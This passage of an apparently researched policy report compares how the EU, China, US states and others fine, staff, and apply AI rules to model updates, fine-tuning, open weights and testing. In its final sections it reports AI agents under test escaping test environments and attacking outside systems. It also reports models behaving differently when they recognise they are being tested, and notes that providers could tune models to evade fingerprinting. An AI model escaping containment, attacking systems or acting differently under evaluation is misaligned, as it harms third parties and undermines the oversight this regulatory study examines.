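| China, amended Cybersecurity Law, gravest cases | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 0.007% | 38 minutes |
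| New York, first violation; California, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| China, missing algorithm filing | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | 0.00007% | 23 seconds |

The amendment that added the AI clause to China's Cybersecurity Law also raised fines. The maximum of 10 million yuan is for extreme consequences, such as an attack that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure, or especially serious effects from banned content that an operator failed to remove. Failing to file a model would not normally qualify, so the amendment raised the penalties for security failures and banned content much more than the penalties for not filing.

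Whether a fine deters depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. If a legally required safety test would delay the imaginary company's next model by two weeks, and the model will earn $100 million a week, skipping the test is worth $200 million. In the EU, a company that cared only about money would skip the test unless it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above one in three. In New York, it would gain $199 million after the fine even if it was certain to be caught.

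A Chinese provider can't gain those two weeks this way, because it may not open the service without a filing number. If it opened anyway and officials suspended the service for four weeks, it would lose $400 million in sales, about 28,000 times the maximum fine for an unfiled algorithm. The American export letter had a comparable effect. If half of the imaginary company's sales came from two models, it would lose about $490 million in 18 days without them, not far below the EU's maximum fine. Keeping a product off the market can therefore cost a company as much as the largest fine in the table, and it takes effect immediately.

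The calculation leaves out the publicity that a lawsuit by New York's attorney general would bring, which might frighten business customers, and the fact that several violations could mean several fines. The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

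For small companies, the EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million matters more than the maximum of 3% of turnover, because it is higher for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with annual turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times that amount, though the requirement that fines be proportionate makes this unlikely.

The European procedure also takes time, so if OpenAI or Anthropic does face proceedings in January, a decision within weeks is very unlikely. After the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and experts can read the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in all, not counting time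 spent in court.

### Powers in use and powers on paper

| Authority | What it has used | What it has not used, or cannot use yet |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, general-purpose models | Information requests to more than 30 companies | Formal proceedings, interim measures and fines; powers over models on the market before August 2025 begin in August 2027 |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | Withheld filing numbers, removal of apps and agents, penalties against accounts | A public count of penalties for missing filings does not exist |
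| South Korea's science ministry | Guidance | Fines, until at least late January 2027 |
| New York | Registration of developers, since November 2026 | Penalties under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| US Commerce Department | One export directive, which it withdrew | A published licence rule for models |

The European column on the left is short partly because the powers are four months old. Adding to it also carries political risk. Bloomberg notes that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and the two most likely targets are American. In a November open letter, summarised by Uuk, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed. They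 also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

### Staff and technical capacity

Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe. That would be about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, if they did nothing else. They would have to read the answers, assess model reports and follow up on incidents. Any formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would take several of them away from the other companies for months. Virkkunen has said that evaluating models is increasingly difficult because they have become so advanced, and that it takes expertise and enough time.

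A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and the Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Advisers can tell officials which tests to run, but they don't replace a permanent team that can run them on a model's weights within the deadline of a formal decision.

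New York has far fewer staff. Its office, DIGIT, got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. An office that small may be able to notice a missing framework, but it is unlikely to be able to judge whether a company's account of its own tests is true.

Chinese regulators do not publish comparable staff numbers, and they run the campaigns while handling a growing number of filings. They save staff time by requiring providers to write the assessment, provincial offices to test the model and platforms to search for offenders. This works for faults visible on a screen, such as a missing filing number or an obscene reply. It would work much less well against an agent that broke into another company's computers during a test, because no platform or member of the public would see it.

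## Models that change, spread or stay inside the company

Officials review one version of a model on one date. Afterwards, its developer may keep training it, other companies may adapt it, and anyone can copy it if the weights are public. A review at launch also comes too late when a model breaks into someone's computers during testing, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### When an update needs a new filing

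If a developer launches a model, trains the same weights for another six weeks and then releases a version that is much better at writing code, it may have to produce a new document, depending on where it offers the model.

In the EU, a developer that changes a model it has already reported to the European Commission does not have to notify the Commission again. According to the Commission, a model's life begins with the main training run, and any later version the same developer makes from it, before or after launch, is still the same model. The developer must keep the technical documentation current and continue to assess systemic risks, but the notification in the Commission's files may describe a much weaker model than the current one.

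Compute used for updates counts towards a model's total. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations starts below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but if updates add 1.5 × 10^24, the total becomes 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. A provider that persuaded the Commission that its model was not among the most advanced must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

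China's requirements are heavier but less precise. According to Sabio, the filing dossier describes the model's version and the company's update procedures, so officials can examine those procedures before launch. After launch, the provider must repeat the safety assessment for "material" updates and report changes to the information it filed. Neither Sabio nor Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives a measure for telling a material update from a minor one.

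A product's legal position can also change when the model does not. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that a new supplier, knowledge base or group of users may alter the conclusion a company reached about its obligations at launch. For example, an assistant built for a company's own staff becomes a public service when the company opens it to customers. The firm advises companies to keep an inventory of their AI tools and note which changes call for a new assessment.

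In California, a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model needs a new transparency report, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The developer first decides whether a change is substantial. If it treats a major update as minor and publishes nothing, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the update was substantial.

### Telling whether a model is still the same

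Rules on updates are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell that a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that outsiders usually can't. A software auditor can identify the exact file they examined by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. But a name such as GPT-4o refers to a service that combines weights, hidden instructions, filters and server software, and the provider can change any of these while keeping the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, without changing the name users saw.

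Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a provider's own labels could solve the problem. OpenAI attached a code to some of its models' answers, meant to identify the configuration that produced each one. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers repeatedly sent one prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. Four of the names were dated versions, which users generally assume to be fixed.

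None of the names had a stable code. Even the most stable, a version dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. An auditor therefore could not use the code to identify the version they had reviewed. The researchers counted only codes, and a change of server hardware or software might be enough to produce a new one, so the experiment doesn't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has since marked the code field as deprecated.

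The paper examines two better methods. One is cryptographic attestation, in which the model runs in a protected part of the provider's hardware. That hardware records the model's weights and settings at startup and signs each answer with a key tied to the record. An auditor who has the record for the reviewed version can check whether that version produced a given answer. The method requires the provider's cooperation and key-management systems that do not yet exist for AI. Even a harmless software update would produce a new record, so a regulator would have to work out which changes mattered.

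Behavioural fingerprinting does not need the provider's cooperation. An outsider sends the model a set of prompts, stores the pattern of its answers, and sends the same prompts again later to check for changes. An earlier tool could tell 42 model versions apart more than 95% of the time with eight prompts, but small changes to one model are harder to detect than differences between two models. A provider that recognised the prompts could also tune an updated model to answer them as the old one did.

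Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. For that, someone has to repeat the safety test with enough questions. Suppose the reviewed version gave clean answers to 95% of the questions in a Chinese security assessment, and the updated version gives clean answers to 93%. Both pass the 90% mark, although the share of bad answers has risen by 40%. If each version answers a fresh sample of 1,000 questions, the expected gap is 20 answers, and the standard deviation of the gap is

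√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.93 × 0.07) ≈ 10.6

The expected gap is less than two standard deviations, so the test could easily miss the decline. With 10,000 questions for each version, the expected gap would be 200 answers and the standard deviation about 34, so the decline would be obvious. The Chinese standard sets only a fixed pass mark. A limit on how far a score may fall between versions would catch this kind of change.

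### When another company modifies the model

In the EU, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure.

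The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, so anyone modifying it becomes a provider only by using more than a third of that, or 8 × 10^24 operations. A hospital group that fine-tunes it on 50 billion tokens of medical text would use 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^10 = 3 × 10^22 operations, about 0.1% of the original compute, and would not become a provider. It would have to train the model on more than 13 trillion tokens to become one.

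Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. With this fallback figure, the hospital group would become a provider at about 5.6 trillion tokens. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers.

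If a company's modification meets the test and the original model does not have systemic risk, the company has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original has systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the modified model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

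The test's weakness is that a small amount of training can make a model more dangerous. Someone who fine-tuned the example model on 10 million tokens of attack code would use 6 × 10^18 operations, one four-millionth of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but its FAQ makes that harder by stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. Also, if three companies modified a model one after another, each using 20% of the original compute, the model would have had 60% more training without any of them becoming a provider.

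China takes almost the opposite approach. A company that offers a fine-tuned model to the public normally needs a full filing, however little compute it used. Sabio says a company is also much more likely to need one if it merges models or materially changes a model's safety layer. The hospital group would therefore need a security assessment and a filing number before opening its medical chatbot to patients. This rule covers the small but dangerous modifications that the European test misses, but it also covers many harmless ones, which adds to the regulator's workload. It does little to stop people who modify models for criminal purposes, because they will not file them.

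### After the weights are public

Under the EU guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to a public repository is its provider, even if another company runs the repository. Open-source models have reduced duties, and their foreign developers need not appoint an EU representative, but only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. A developer loses the exemption if it bans commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. It also does so if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Licences may still restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

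China's filing rules apply to the service that someone builds on a model's weights. If 20 companies download the same model and each opens a chatbot to the public, all 20 need a full filing. Someone who runs the model at home for their own use does not need one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe another problem for users of a hosted copy. The host may have compressed or altered the model while keeping its name, in which case a safety test of the original is weak evidence about the copy's safety.

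Developers can't recall weights after publishing them, so the decision to publish matters more than any later duty. Several Chinese developers became more cautious in late 2026. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had removed some cyberattack abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai did publish the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

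Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the commerce ministry's October proposal, which would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Developers also had evidence of misuse. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Withholding weights also pushes customers towards Alibaba's paid service, so the export proposal doesn't fully explain the company's decision.

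Fangcun AI's founder, Xiaojian Li, told the reporters that removing attack material from training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. Anyone who has the weights can still fine-tune the model on such material, and the example above shows that this may take little compute.

### Foreign providers

The EU's duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Cross-border supply chains make that company harder to identify. Suppose an American developer sells access to its model to a Brazilian company, which builds a translation app and sells it in Spain. The Commission treats the American developer as the model's provider once the app is on sale there.

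The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU when it supplies the model. If the Brazilian company sells the app in Spain anyway, it becomes the model's provider and must publish a summary of the training data. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for the model, but the Brazilian company may be unable to comply if it has never seen the data.

China relies on blocking services from abroad that break its rules. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration can tell the relevant organisations to take technical and other measures against them. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal considers it impractical for a foreign company to serve the Chinese public directly from a model overseas.

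Most foreign companies connect to a filed Chinese model through a Chinese legal entity instead of filing their own, as BMW did for its in-car assistant. Siemens filed its own model, Xiaoyu, in December 2025, seven months before Apple. A company that uses a Chinese model may still have to comply with data export rules if it sends usage logs to its headquarters abroad or lets foreign staff view data held in China.

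Officials can block an online service, but blocking does not work on model files. When a Chinese company downloads a foreign open-weight model and offers it to the public, officials have to rely on that company to submit the filing.

### Testing and internal use

Two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 agents that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, ECO reports. A Claude model under test attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg. Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

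Rules that start at release do not reach this stage. The table compares how far three systems extend.

| | Testing and internal use | Release | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notification once a developer knows that a model will cross the compute threshold; the reach of other duties is in dispute | All duties for the model | Same model, with current documents and continuing risk assessment |
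| California | Large developers' frameworks and regular risk summaries cover internal use | Transparency report | New report for a substantially modified version |
| China | No filing if the public has no access | Filing number needed | New assessment after a material update |

The EU's position is the most contested. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On this reading, the Act does not require a developer to contain a model before it escapes.

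Some lawyers reject even this limited reading, and they have a good argument. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a break-in is hard to describe as a supply. The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on a further-trained version of a model already on sale in the EU. Under its guidelines, the two versions would count as the same model, so the duty to assess risks would cover both.

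Under the guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would probably have to meet the duties for providers, but one that used it only for laboratory experiments probably would not. When a test goes wrong, the AI Office may therefore depend on what companies choose to tell it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent questions to the two companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

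California's law deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If a developer promised in its framework to isolate agents under test and did not, the attorney general could sue. But a short test may not count as "extensive" use. The state also normally receives summaries of internal risks only every three months, so it could learn of a dangerous test long after it ended.

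China's Interim Measures exempt internal use. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2026, covers development and includes a section on managing the risks of agents from design to shutdown, but it is not binding. Although no US federal law sets rules for internal use, the June export letter to Anthropic restricted it by barring the company's foreign employees from the models.

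Testing before release has limits, because researchers have found evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. Testing can also take place outside the developer's control. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack anyone else's systems. If it had, investigators would have had to decide whether the developer or the institute was responsible. The duties in the table fall mainly on developers and providers, so they offer little guidance on how an outside tester should contain a model.
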